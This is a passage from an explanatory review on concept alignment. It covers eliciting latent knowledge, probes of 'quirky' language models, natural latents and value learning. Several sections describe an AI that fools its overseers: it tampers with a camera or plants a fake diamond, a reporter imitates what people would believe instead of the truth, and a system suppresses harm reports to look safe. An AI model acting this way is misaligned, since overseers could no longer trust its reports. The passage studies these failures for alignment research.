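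*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, April 2026) ties each concept to a set of learned example pictures, called prototypes. The model cuts an image into parts, finds the most similar prototype for each part and looks up that prototype's concepts in a table. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", "red" means looking like one of those two pictures. A person can go through the table and remove bad prototypes or correct their concepts.

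The researchers trained the model on pictures of digits with deliberately faulty labels. Removing the wrong prototypes then raised accuracy on the concepts from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. The model recognised concepts in photographs of birds about as well as a standard bottleneck model, but did slightly worse on celebrity faces, at 78.5% against 81.3%. More prototypes improve accuracy but take people longer to check.

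Whoever checks the table also becomes part of the reference group. Everyone can agree that a picture shows a 4 and not a 9, but doctors correcting prototypes of "harm" would move the concept towards their own. The experiments used only images, so a table for "harm" would need a text version. Its main advantage would be letting the team show the same table to both groups and see which rows each would change.

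The second tool is a benchmark for embeddings that Li, Groos and Bent (2026) described in *Aligned Machine* in November. People see two pairs of words or pictures and choose the pair whose members are more alike. A model's answer is the pair with the higher cosine similarity. The first release contains 2,875 judgements, 25 from each of 115 volunteers, covering 872 different comparisons. Seven text models agreed with people on 57% to 69% of the word comparisons. Five models that handle both images and text averaged 52% to 57% over all types of comparison.

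People hardly agreed with one another, so these scores are less poor than they look. On the 161 comparisons that exactly two people answered, the two chose the same pair 52.8% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.056 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). If 62% of people prefer one option, two random people agree about 53% of the time, and a model that always picks the more popular option matches only about 62% of individual answers. This ceiling is rough because there are so few comparisons, but it is a fairer standard than 100%.

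An even split between two options gives the lowest possible chance agreement, 50%, so the nearly even split here can't explain the low kappa, though the researchers think it partly does by raising chance agreement. The low figure must come from differences between people, careless answers or both, and the data can't separate these because nobody answered the same question twice. The benchmark also can't show whether groups differ, because it stores no personal details about the volunteers, who came through social media posts. The researchers plan to give all participants some of the same comparisons in the next version.

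### What a report should disclose

Researchers should report who wrote or chose the items, how many covered each topic, and how they selected anchors from the pool. They should also report whether the selection used the models' own representations, as it did in some tests by Yu and colleagues.

Researchers should report how many judges they used, how they recruited them, the exact instructions they gave, and how often judges from the same group agreed. Age, sex and nationality are useful but may not be the most informative details. According to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), earlier research found that raters' moral values and rating habits predict safety labels better than broad demographic categories do, although data on values and habits are harder to collect. Publishing each judge's answers under an anonymous code would let others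 regroup the judges later.

Readers need to know the layer, similarity measure, kind of map and any penalty used in the fitting, along with the score that the same map gets on an untrained model. The results should include the spread across redrawn examples and the score on another group's items with each group's labels. In the invented case, readers given only the 84 would miss the failure on the moderators' texts. Adding the 71 would let them see the failure, but to understand its cause they would also need the 74 and the number of texts on which the two groups disagreed.

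## What the choice of examples means for ontology identification

The team in the invented case can test its maps of "harm" because doctors and moderators can read the test texts and label them. But a model may come to represent facts that nobody can check, such as whether a drug it has designed will damage people's livers in twenty years. People would have to trust the map without labels to test it against. Ontology identification matters most in these cases, but the examples have to come from cases that people can label.

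### A diamond maximiser that learns new physics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, illustrated the problem with diamond, a concept that seems easy to define. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes a *diamond maximiser*, an imaginary AI with unlimited computing power that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. A diamond consists of carbon atoms, each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Someone who wants to give the AI this goal may not know what carbon atoms consist of, and even someone who does may be unable to find carbon in the AI's picture of the world.

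Suppose the designers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build an agent that can consider only universes of indivisible atoms, in which every carbon atom is an object of type 6. Its goal is to maximise the number of type-6 objects bonded to four other type-6 objects. Experiments then reveal effects that depend on nuclei and quantum physics. The simplest explanation the agent can consider is that a giant computer built of indivisible atoms is simulating these effects and controlling the agent's webcam. The agent therefore tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer, and ordinary diamonds no longer count toward its goal.

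A sensible agent would instead decide that "carbon" had meant nuclei with six protons all along. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and doesn't offer even a tentative formula for it.

Rebinding also raises questions that the designers' examples can't settle. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Designers who had never heard of neutrons couldn't have chosen examples to show whether it counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, once people know that minds have parts and chimpanzees have some of them. The answer depends on what people value as well as on facts about brains.

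The agent could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them in its new model of the world. Arbital expects the problem to arise long before an AI discovers new physics, when it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

### Two translators that agree on every label

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this into a problem about trained models. Their report for the Alignment Research Center imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. A *predictor* uses the camera footage so far and a possible plan to predict what the camera will show next. People then choose plans whose predicted footage looks good, but the footage also looks good if a plan replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera.

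The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't predict the footage correctly. The researchers therefore consider adding a *reporter*, a second part of the network that reads the predictor's internal numbers and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People would train it on cases they understand and hope it also answers honestly in cases they don't.

To see what the reporter might learn, they suppose that the predictor and the person both reason with a *Bayes net*, a set of variables with probabilities that specify how they depend on one another. The person has one variable for where the diamond is. The predictor may instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A *direct translator* searches the predictor's variables for the diamond and sets the person's variable accordingly. A *human simulator* looks only at the predicted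 footage and works out what a person who saw it would believe. Their answers to "Is the diamond in the room?" differ in only one of these cases:

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes | Yes, wrongly |

If the training set contains only the first two kinds of case, both reporters get every label right. More cases of these kinds wouldn't distinguish the reporters, just as more pairs along one line couldn't rule out a mirror-image map. Adding the third kind would be worse, because people would label those cases wrongly and the human simulator would fit the wrong labels better.

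Replacing the people who label the cases helps only if the new people know more. On a question of fact, a direct translator gives the same answer whoever supplied the labels, but a human simulator trained on the doctors' labels would reproduce what doctors would conclude, including their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to questions with unambiguous answers, so their argument doesn't depend on disagreement about what "diamond" means. With "harm", the team would also have to deal with disagreement about what the word means.

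### Labels from people who know more

A person can produce more informative labels by operating the vault and trying to fool the others. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. If the operator supplies the labels, a reporter that imitates the observer will make mistakes in training.

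But a reporter could imitate an ideal observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. It would match the operator's labels as well as a direct translator could, yet still fail if the AI exploited a fact about transistors that no person knows.

AI assistants could help people label more cases by teaching them such facts. But training a network to acquire knowledge may take far fewer resources than explaining that knowledge to people. A network might learn to predict how proteins fold long before anyone could build an assistant to explain why each one folds that way. For any given amount of resources, the predictor might therefore use information that even well-assisted people lack.

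People could also adopt whatever Bayes net makes the best predictions, even if they could never have found it by doing science. But the best net might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who used it would predict the footage very well but would no longer know how to answer the original question. They would have to work out which parts of the net correspond to a diamond, which is the problem they started with.

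### Penalties that might break the tie

Researchers can instead keep the same labels and add a penalty to the training error, as they do when they fit a translation map. If the two reporters have the same error, training favours the one with the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues tried several penalties and found a possible failure for each.

A complexity penalty can favour a direct translator over a human simulator, because the translator needs only a rule for finding each concept, while the simulator has to contain a model of how a person thinks. But the rule gets longer as the predictor's model of the world moves further from the person's, for example from solid objects to molecules, then atoms, then fields. The complexity of simulating a person stays the same, so with a large enough predictor the penalty favours the simulator.

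A direct translator may need less computation than a simulator, because it can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, while a simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning for each question. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, looking up and combining the right ones might take longer than imitating a person. The researchers found this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones, because training cases that require hard enough reasoning might give the translator a lasting advantage.

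Penalising a reporter for using the predictor's later results does not always favour the translator. The penalty seems to help because the predictor has to compute that a thief takes the diamond before it can compute everything the camera will show. But suppose a thief first rigs the camera so that nobody could ever notice a theft, and only then decides whether to steal. A reporter that predicts what people will believe can answer "yes, the diamond is safe" once the predictor has computed that the camera is rigged, before it has computed whether the theft takes place.

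A simulator needs only the footage, so it should work with any predictor that produces footage. A translator is tied to one predictor's variables. Penalising reporters that work with many predictors would therefore favour the translator, unless the simulator stored a description of its own predictor and used it to give nonsense with any other. Storing the description would take little space if the predictor were simple to describe, as a few physical laws applied to a huge number of atoms would be.

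Suppose two break-ins are almost identical, except that the tampering is visible in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that case is being inconsistent, and is probably simulating a person. But a more elaborate simulator could invent stories that pass every check people can apply. The computation this takes depends mostly on the checks and not on the size of the predictor, so it could still take less computation than translating from a very large predictor. Christiano and colleagues call this last argument "very far from watertight".

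None of this shows that training would usually produce a human simulator. The researchers wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any method if they could describe one plausible situation in which it fails. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at about 50%. Experiments can address the separate question of whether easy examples are good enough in practice.

### Probes tested on another speaker's hard questions

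In the closest experiment, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) retrained eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". With "Bob" in the prompt, for instance, a model trained on addition problems accepts an answer only if its first digit is one too high, and a model trained on questions about capitals picks the most populous city in the region.

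The researchers trained probes on the model's representations of the easiest quarter of Alice's questions. They then tested the probes on the hardest quarter of Bob's, where the model's answers were unreliable. A probe should match Bob's answers if it had learned to detect what the model would say, but not if it had learned to detect the right answer.

They scored each probe by how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour it recovered:

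(AUC of the probe − AUC of the floor) / (AUC of the ceiling − AUC of the floor)

The floor, a probe trained on Bob's own wrong labels, averaged 0.53. The ceiling, a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts, averaged 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap. It recovered 92% of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% on science exam questions.

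Mallen and colleagues point out that the training examples did not settle whether the probe should find "the correct answer" or "what the model will output", because the two always agree for Alice. Which one the probe found depended partly on the layer. Probes in the middle layers tended to follow the truth, while some in later layers followed the output. The same examples and labels could therefore lead to different concepts, depending on which layer the fitting method used.

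Methods that needed few or no labels did not solve the problem. Two of them look for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. Both recovered 54% of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy questions, but when fitted to all the questions from both speakers, one recovered only 15% and the other 36%. One of these methods also recovered none of the gap when the wording of the prompts varied, on the one model tested this way.

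The results are encouraging, but the experiment leaves out the hardest part of the original problem. Alice is right about hard questions as well as easy ones, so a probe that detects what she would say scores the same as one that detects the truth. Testing for a human simulator would require a speaker who is right about easy questions and wrong about hard ones, and a probe trained only on the easy ones. The models had also learned from human text, so they probably already had concepts close to those in the questions.

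Models may well contain separate directions for truth and for what people believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe for falsehoods that people of a past era believed was nearly orthogonal to a probe for truth. It also cautions that truth probes may track how likely or coherent a statement sounds. If a team's labels were both true and widely believed, the team could not tell from them which of these directions it had found.

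### When easy examples are not enough

Later studies give less reason to trust easy examples. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts often failed when the model had to combine several facts, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." The probes also became less reliable as arithmetic problems took more steps. Some of these failures may have occurred because the model had not worked out the answer. Simpler combinations caused less trouble in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), where probes trained on single facts also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well with "or" on some topics.

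Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when something other than truth stands out in the data. In one test, a language model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, and a character in the prompt agreed with one of them at random. In another, it had to judge whether statements from a fact-checking website were true. Even when the prompt asked about truth, most methods sorted these statements by political leaning, which was more prominent in the model's representations.

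One of the methods was a probe trained on an easy task, deciding which of two numbers is larger. Others used no correct labels. None performed reliably on any of the study's three kinds of challenge: going from easy training tasks to hard cases, training sets with very few false examples, and questions with no definite answer. Combining easy labels with unlabelled hard cases helped only in some tests. Canavan and colleagues used versions of Llama 3.1, so the exact scores may not carry over to current models.

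Other researchers have tried to elicit a model's knowledge without relying on one probe. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to hint at a secret word and recovered the word by questioning the model and by examining its internals. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second personality inside the model, with access to the same internal states, to report what it finds. *MechELK* (2026) uses quirky models as one of its benchmarks. In all of these tests the researchers know the right answer, which they need to measure progress. The secret word is also an ordinary English word, so finding it doesn't require translating between different ontologies.

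### Where would the extra information come from?

*Implications of automated ontology identification* (2022), a response to the report by Christiano and colleagues, argues that some guarantees are too strong to be possible. It considers a method that takes correct answers to a question on an *easy set* of cases and produces a reporter. The reporter is *conservative*, meaning it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", and *helpful*, meaning it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

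If such a method always worked, one could repeat it. The reporter's new "yes" answers would all be correct, so one could add them to the easy set and run the method again on the larger set. If every round could add something until no cases remained, the process would stop only when it had classified every case correctly. A small set of simple examples would then have fixed the concept everywhere, even in situations that would make people rethink it.

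The write-up gives the example of a paragliding event that distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. An experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organisers could reasonably have extended their categories in several ways, and they chose one based on what they wanted to use the categories for. A method that extended every concept correctly would need information about such purposes. But the easy set contained only answers to factual questions, so it is unclear where the method would have got that information.

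According to the argument, a method that stopped before reaching such cases would have the same difficulty, because it would have to recognise when people would want to revise a concept. The write-up presents this as an informal argument, not a proof of impossibility.

Commenters raised several objections:

- **Repetition adds no information.** The later rounds use only what the first examples and the method's assumptions already imply. The reply in the comments accepts this but says that it leaves open how much the first examples imply.
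- **The process might never reach the interesting cases.** Suppose the question is whether an essay is about astrology and the easy set contains only short, simple essays. Each round could add essays that end in one more blank space. The set would grow forever without including a single difficult essay.
- **Small errors accumulate.** Imagine a machine with 20 switches, and therefore about a million possible states, half of them safe. If the method adds one safe state per round and is wrong once in 1,024 rounds, it will mislabel about 500 states. Treating each guess as less certain than the examples behind it would avoid the paradox, and the reply agreed.
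- **A reporter can decline to answer.** It could say "ambiguous" if the diamond has been taken apart and reassembled molecule by molecule. A planner could then choose plans in which the diamond is clearly safe.

The last suggestion would be enough for many practical purposes, but it requires the reporter to recognise an unusual case. An example from the comments shows why this is hard. Suppose a surgical robot can turn a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth and starves. Moving or rotating the dog would have been harmless, and so would mirroring a diamond. A reporter can't tell which changes matter from geometry alone, because that also depends on what people want, such as for their dogs to be able to eat.

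The argument is right that this information has to come from somewhere, but the labelled examples are only one possible source. It can also come from the fitting method, which makes some ways of extending a concept more likely than others. For a language model, it can come from the training text too, where people have written a great deal about what they want for their dogs. The writers of that text then become part of the reference group, even though the team never asked them for a label.

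*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that finds labels that are consistent according to a model, without human labels. To make the method fail, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem favored mentions of the sun. A model can fill in a concept that many people share and write about, but it needs examples to learn a preference peculiar to one person or a small group.

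### Natural latents, the best case for shared concepts

The choice of examples would matter much less if the world itself divided into concepts that any good model had to include. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical version of this idea. They point out that babies learn words from only a handful of examples. A baby must therefore do most of the work of finding things a word could refer to before hearing the word.

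Their setting has two agents, Alice and Bob (no relation to the quirky speakers), who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with its own *latent variable*, something it doesn't observe directly. Alice's latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ). Once Alice knows Λ, learning about one part tells her nothing more about the other.
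- **Redundancy:** Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂). Alice can work out Λ from either part alone.

The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions. Measuring one region gives the same temperature as measuring another, so temperature is redundant. Once someone knows the temperature, the exact motions of molecules in one region reveal almost nothing else about the motions in a distant region, so temperature mediates between them.

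The central theorem is that any latent that mediates between the two parts determines any latent that is redundant across them. Λ is redundant, which means that each part alone contains the information in Λ. Bob's latent mediates, which means that it accounts for everything the parts share. Bob's latent must therefore contain the information in Λ, however differently he thinks about the world.

The converse also holds if Alice wants a guarantee for every mediating latent Bob might use. Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two. Alice's latent must be a function of each of these, so she must be able to work it out from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

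The theorem tolerates small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell illustrate with a coin of unknown bias. Someone flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails was more common, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches usually give the same answer, so the majority result is nearly redundant, with an error of about 0.058 bits. The coin's bias mediates between the batches, so by the theorem the bias determines the majority result with at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

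The theorem gives a team good reason to expect that some concepts exist in any sufficiently good model, and this reason doesn't rely on the modest similarity that researchers have measured between real models. But the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. The agents must still agree on how to divide the world into parts and find out which word refers to which latent. The translation might also be very complicated, so a penalty on complexity could favor a human simulator instead.

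### Does "harm" meet the conditions?

Wentworth and Lorell's examples are physical or statistical, such as temperature and the bias of a die. A value-laden concept can be tested against the same conditions. Suppose the two parts are a patient's drug chart and the next day's blood test. The drug and dose are roughly natural across these parts, because they can be inferred from either part and explain most of the connection between the two.

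"Harm" does worse on mediation. If we know only that the patient came to harm, the chart and the blood test are still closely related, because both depend on which drug the nurse gave. But the main theorem can apply to a concept that doesn't mediate. If a doctor could recognise harm from the chart alone and from the blood test alone, "harm" would be redundant, and any model whose latent mediated between the chart and the test would contain enough information to determine whether the patient came to harm.

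Many cases of harm fail the redundancy condition too. When a surgeon opens a patient's chest, a scan may show the wound but not whether the patient consented, and the consent form doesn't show whether the operation went wrong. A threat that nobody acts on may leave no trace outside the message. In these cases a person has to combine the parts to judge whether there was harm, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

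Even where the guarantee holds, people still have to decide which events count as harm. Suppose a natural latent distinguishes ten kinds of event. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to sort them into harm and not harm, and the model contains enough information for all of them. If the doctors label seven of the kinds, eight ways remain. Under the theorem, the doctors' version and the moderators' version are equally translatable, so choosing between them requires examples or some other statement of what people mean.

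Rare events cause another difficulty. If harm occurs in one case in 1,000, its total uncertainty is only about 0.011 bits. The coin example allows a margin of 0.12 bits, about ten times as much, so a latent could stay within that margin and contain no information about harm.

The stolen diamond example has the same weakness. If the two parts are the room and the camera footage, "the diamond is there" is redundant as long as the camera works, but not when a thief leaves a perfect fake. If such thefts are rare, the approximate theorem still holds on average, but it guarantees nothing in the cases that worried Christiano and colleagues.

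Natural latents therefore give a team reason to expect that different reference groups will lead it to the same "dose" or "injury" in a good model, but much less reason to expect the same line between harmful and harmless events.

### Concepts for which people have no examples

A model may also have concepts that no person has. People can't supply labelled examples of these concepts, so the examples have to come from the model. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that predicts society using unfamiliar principles that don't refer to individual people, but they worry more about messy differences that nobody could describe as concepts.

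AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for directions in its latent space that separated the lines of play it preferred from worse alternatives. They kept the directions that seemed absent from human games and that another network could learn from examples. They then gave four grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts and let them study AlphaZero's moves, and all four improved when tested on new positions.

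Here AlphaZero provides the judgements and people learn from them, which reverses the usual roles. The choice of examples still matters, because the researchers decided what counted as new and teachable. A higher score shows that the grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves, but they might have learned a simpler rule that works in the test positions and fails elsewhere, much as a human simulator passes every test that people can label. Chess players can easily discover such failures because they can keep testing the idea against a strong program, whereas a concept about the effects of a new drug might take decades to test.

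Even a concept that people can learn may have no name. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that people should coin new words for machine concepts, because using familiar words for them invites misunderstanding. They proposed the same for human concepts that models don't represent precisely. A researcher can teach a model a new word by adding it to the vocabulary and adjusting only the numbers that represent it. Training continues until the word has the desired effect in a set of examples, such as making answers a certain length.

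A new word avoids assuming that the model's concept matches what people mean by "harm". But its meaning still comes from the examples used to train it, and a word trained on the doctors' cases could behave differently from one trained on the moderators'. If the concept is the model's own, people also need a way to find out when they have misunderstood it. They could predict how the model will apply the word to new cases and compare their predictions with what it does, though this would test only their understanding of how the model uses the word, not whether the model is right.

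## What the choice of examples means for specifying values

A developer who has found a model's concept of "harm" may want the model to prevent harm. People want patients to be safe, including patients they will never hear about, and not just to read reports that contain no harm. Stating that goal requires referring to things people can't observe directly, and labelled examples are one way to do that.

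### What a value refers to

John Wentworth set out this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), before working with Lorell on natural latents. Wentworth models a person as choosing actions to maximise the expected value of *u*(*X*). *X* is the set of variables in the person's own picture of the world, and *u* measures how much the person likes a given state of those variables. Most of the variables are latent, which means people have to infer them, as they infer someone's happiness from a smile.

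An AI meant to help this person has to work out what each variable corresponds to, in the world or in its own model of it. Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*. Trees are a fairly easy case, because they form a repeating pattern that helps any observer make predictions. Ghosts are harder, because someone may sincerely want ghosts to be happy, but no state of the world would count as success. If the AI adopts the person's model of the world, it may predict badly, but a better model may lack the variable, as in the diamond case.

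Labelled examples can point an AI to human values, but people can label only what they notice. In Wentworth's illustration, an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world has an ongoing genocide, but few of the pictures show it, so the person often ranks that world no lower than the others. The AI may conclude that people mainly object to mass graves in the news. Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead would work only if they could foresee the consequences. Observing people's own choices isn't enough either, because those choices reveal nothing about how much people value the happiness of strangers they never affect.

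The doctors in the invented case could make the same mistake. Suppose they compare two hospital policies by reading incident reports. Under the first policy, nurses give 50 overdoses and report 40 of them. Under the second, they give 100 and report 20. Doctors who see only the reports will label the second policy safer. They mean to label harm to patients, but their labels fit "reported harm" better, just as labels based on camera footage fitted a simulator of people's beliefs. A model that only classifies texts will get some of them wrong, but for a model that acts on the labels, discouraging reports may be the easiest way to succeed.

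### Inferring goals from people who misunderstand a situation

People's behaviour can also serve as examples of what they value. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a person's goals from a sequence of actions, ζ. It gives each possible reward function *R*, a numerical description of the person's goals, a probability by Bayes' rule:

*P*(*R* | ζ) ∝ *P*(ζ | *R*) *P*(*R*)

To work out how likely the actions are under each *R*, the observer usually assumes that the person plans fairly well and knows what each action leads to. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, studied what happens when the person plans with a simplified picture instead, which they call a *construal*. Someone who doesn't know what a bike lane is may stand in one, and an observer who overlooks this might conclude that the person wants a bicycle to hit them.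 The remedy is to infer the goals and the construal *T̃* together:

*P*(*R*, *T̃* | ζ) ∝ *P*(ζ | *R*, *T̃*) *P*(*R*, *T̃*)

In one of their examples, Alice can get coffee from a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. She prefers the bakery, but sometimes she can reach it only through buildings that she doesn't know are unlocked. To see how the two methods differ, suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer sees Alice in three neighbourhoods. In one, the bakery is on an open street, and she goes there. In the other two, it is behind unlocked buildings, and she goes to the fast-food restaurant. When she believes she can reach both, she picks her favourite 90% of the time.

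| Alice prefers | Knows the buildings are unlocked | Probability of her three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Fast food | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An observer who assumes Alice knows about the buildings uses only the first two rows and is 90% sure she prefers fast food. An observer who starts out treating all four rows as equally likely ends up 83% sure she prefers the bakery.

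Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on the loss from ignoring the construal. The limit is proportional to the largest error in the observer's assumption about what the person thinks each action leads to. It also contains the factor γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight given to each future step relative to the one before. This factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so even a small misunderstanding could matter a great deal in long-term planning, although actual losses may be far smaller than the limit.

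They tested the idea with simulated walkers on three grids, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Blocks stood in the way, but walkers could pass through some of their squares, called notches. In the hardest case, the walker preferred the pink goal but ignored the notches, so it reached pink on only one grid. The standard method inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink. In the other cases, the two methods did about equally well.

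When 100 people watched the same walks, 70% identified the preference correctly in the hardest case and 98% or 99% in the other three. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and at 0.76 with the standard method's, but each correlation is based on only four scenarios, too few to show that the difference is real. The instructions had also warned that a walker might overlook the notches, so the experiment shows that people can allow for someone else's ignorance when warned of it, but not that they do so unprompted.

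The researchers chose the concepts in this experiment. A walker either understood notches or didn't, and the joint method considered no other possibility. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-written list of concepts would be inadequate in real settings. One of their examples is a surgeon who unknowingly leaves an instrument inside a patient. A medical assistant shouldn't assume the surgeon meant to leave it there, but it can avoid that mistake only if it considers the possibility that the surgeon doesn't know.

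An observer's assumptions about what people know can also outweigh the evidence from their behaviour. If the observer starts out 99% sure that Alice knows about the unlocked buildings, then after the same three choices it is 82% sure that she prefers fast food. A system that readily assumes ignorance could make the opposite error and dismiss a patient's informed refusal of treatment as a misunderstanding.

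Labels, like behaviour, can make a difference in beliefs look like a difference in values. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concept Alignment* that a young child who sees equal amounts of juice in a tall glass and a short one will think the tall glass holds more. The child may call an equal split unfair even though both child and adult want equal shares. A team that relied on the child's label alone would record a disagreement about values when the child and adult disagree only about volume. When doctors and moderators label a text differently, the team should therefore ask what each group thinks happened before concluding that they value different things.

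### Learning values from human similarity judgements

A system that learns values from feedback can't get a rating for every action, so it has to judge unrated actions by their similarity to rated ones. If someone penalises a robot for stealing sweets, the robot's representations determine what else it avoids. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tests whether human-like representations make this learning faster and safer.

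The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or taking a break from remote work. Twenty people rated every action from 0 to 100 for morality, and other groups of 20 did the same for nine other qualities, including fairness, honesty and compassion. Another 200 people judged how similar the actions were, with more than 20 judgements for each of the 1,225 pairs. They also obtained a similarity table from each of 20 language models. The correlation between these tables and the human one ranged from 0.06 to 0.40.

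A simple learning program then used one table at a time. In its basic form, it predicts the rating of a new action as

*ŷ* = *k*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*y*

where *y* lists the ratings it has received, *K* holds the similarities among the rated actions, and *k* holds the similarities between those actions and the new one. The program had 1,000 turns. On each turn, it chose from ten actions and received a slightly noisy version of the human rating. It learned from 25 of the actions, and the researchers then tested it on the other 25 without further feedback.

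Tables closer to the human one generally gave better results. For morality, the correlation between a table's similarity to the human one and the average rating of the chosen actions was 0.36 during learning and 0.63 on new actions. Most of the other qualities showed the same pattern, but a more human-like table didn't help predict the difficulty of new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual for an average table to capture it.

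The safety results depend partly on whether one counts all actions rated below 50 or only the very low-rated ones. During learning, programs with more human-like tables chose slightly more actions rated below 50 for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty. Wynn and colleagues report that the extra actions were just below 50, while very low-rated actions became rarer. On new actions, these programs made fewer bad choices for all four qualities.

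The program made about 38 immoral choices in 1,000 turns when its similarity table came from human judgments. In a control experiment that used an irrelevant measure of similarity, the length of the descriptions, it made 594. In simulations, programs with poor enough tables did worse than a standard method that ignores similarity.

The benefit was much smaller when nine language models chose actions directly. Most averaged fewer than one immoral choice, and a model's similarity to people correlated only weakly (0.10) with its average rating. These models had probably already learned to avoid the bad actions from extensive training on human preferences, so the test was too easy to reveal much.

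The ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the researchers averaged both the ratings and the similarity judgements. Since they recruited both sets of people through the same website, the study doesn't show whether one group's similarity judgements help a system learn another group's values. A direct test would combine the doctors' similarity judgements with the moderators' ratings, and vice versa. If cruel and kind messages were close together in the doctors' table, the program would also apply a penalty for one to the other, and it would need more feedback to tell them apart.

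### Abstract words and untranslatable values

People usually express values in abstract words, and models seem to associate these words with different things than people do. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou repeated two psychology experiments with 21 language models in *The Grounding Gap* (May 2026). The models listed four or five properties, situations or associations for each abstract word. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

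Another language model sorted the answers into four categories. In the first experiment, these were senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social content, and verbal associations. For each category, the researchers correlated how often it came up for each word in people's answers with how often it came up in a model's answers, then averaged the four correlations. The best model reached about 0.38 in the first experiment, with 293 words, and 0.37 in the second, with 235. The corresponding figures between people were about 0.97 and 0.92.

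Models gave too many verbal associations and too few emotions and inner states. They resembled one another more than they resembled people. The test included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since been released, but larger models did no better than smaller ones, so there is little reason to expect that the newer ones have closed the gap.

The human figures compare the averages of two halves of the same group, which cancels out much of the variation between individuals, so they don't show that any two people agree almost perfectly. The people in the first experiment responded to German words, while the models received English translations. The scores measure what kinds of things a word brings to mind, so a model with a low score might still apply the word correctly.

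Models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues told them which aspects to consider. The best model's ratings of 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as emotion, morality and colour, had a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, against a human ceiling of about 0.87. Models therefore seem to have much of the relevant information but don't use it as people do when answering freely.

The choice of examples matters for words such as "fair" and "harm" because teams increasingly ask language models to write the examples that define a concept. If the pattern carries over, a model asked simply for examples of harm might produce many that are close to the words "injury" and "damage" and too few about humiliation or fear. A team could ask for these aspects explicitly, but it would have to know which ones matter to the people concerned. It would be safer to collect the first examples from those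 people and use a model only to add variations for them to check.

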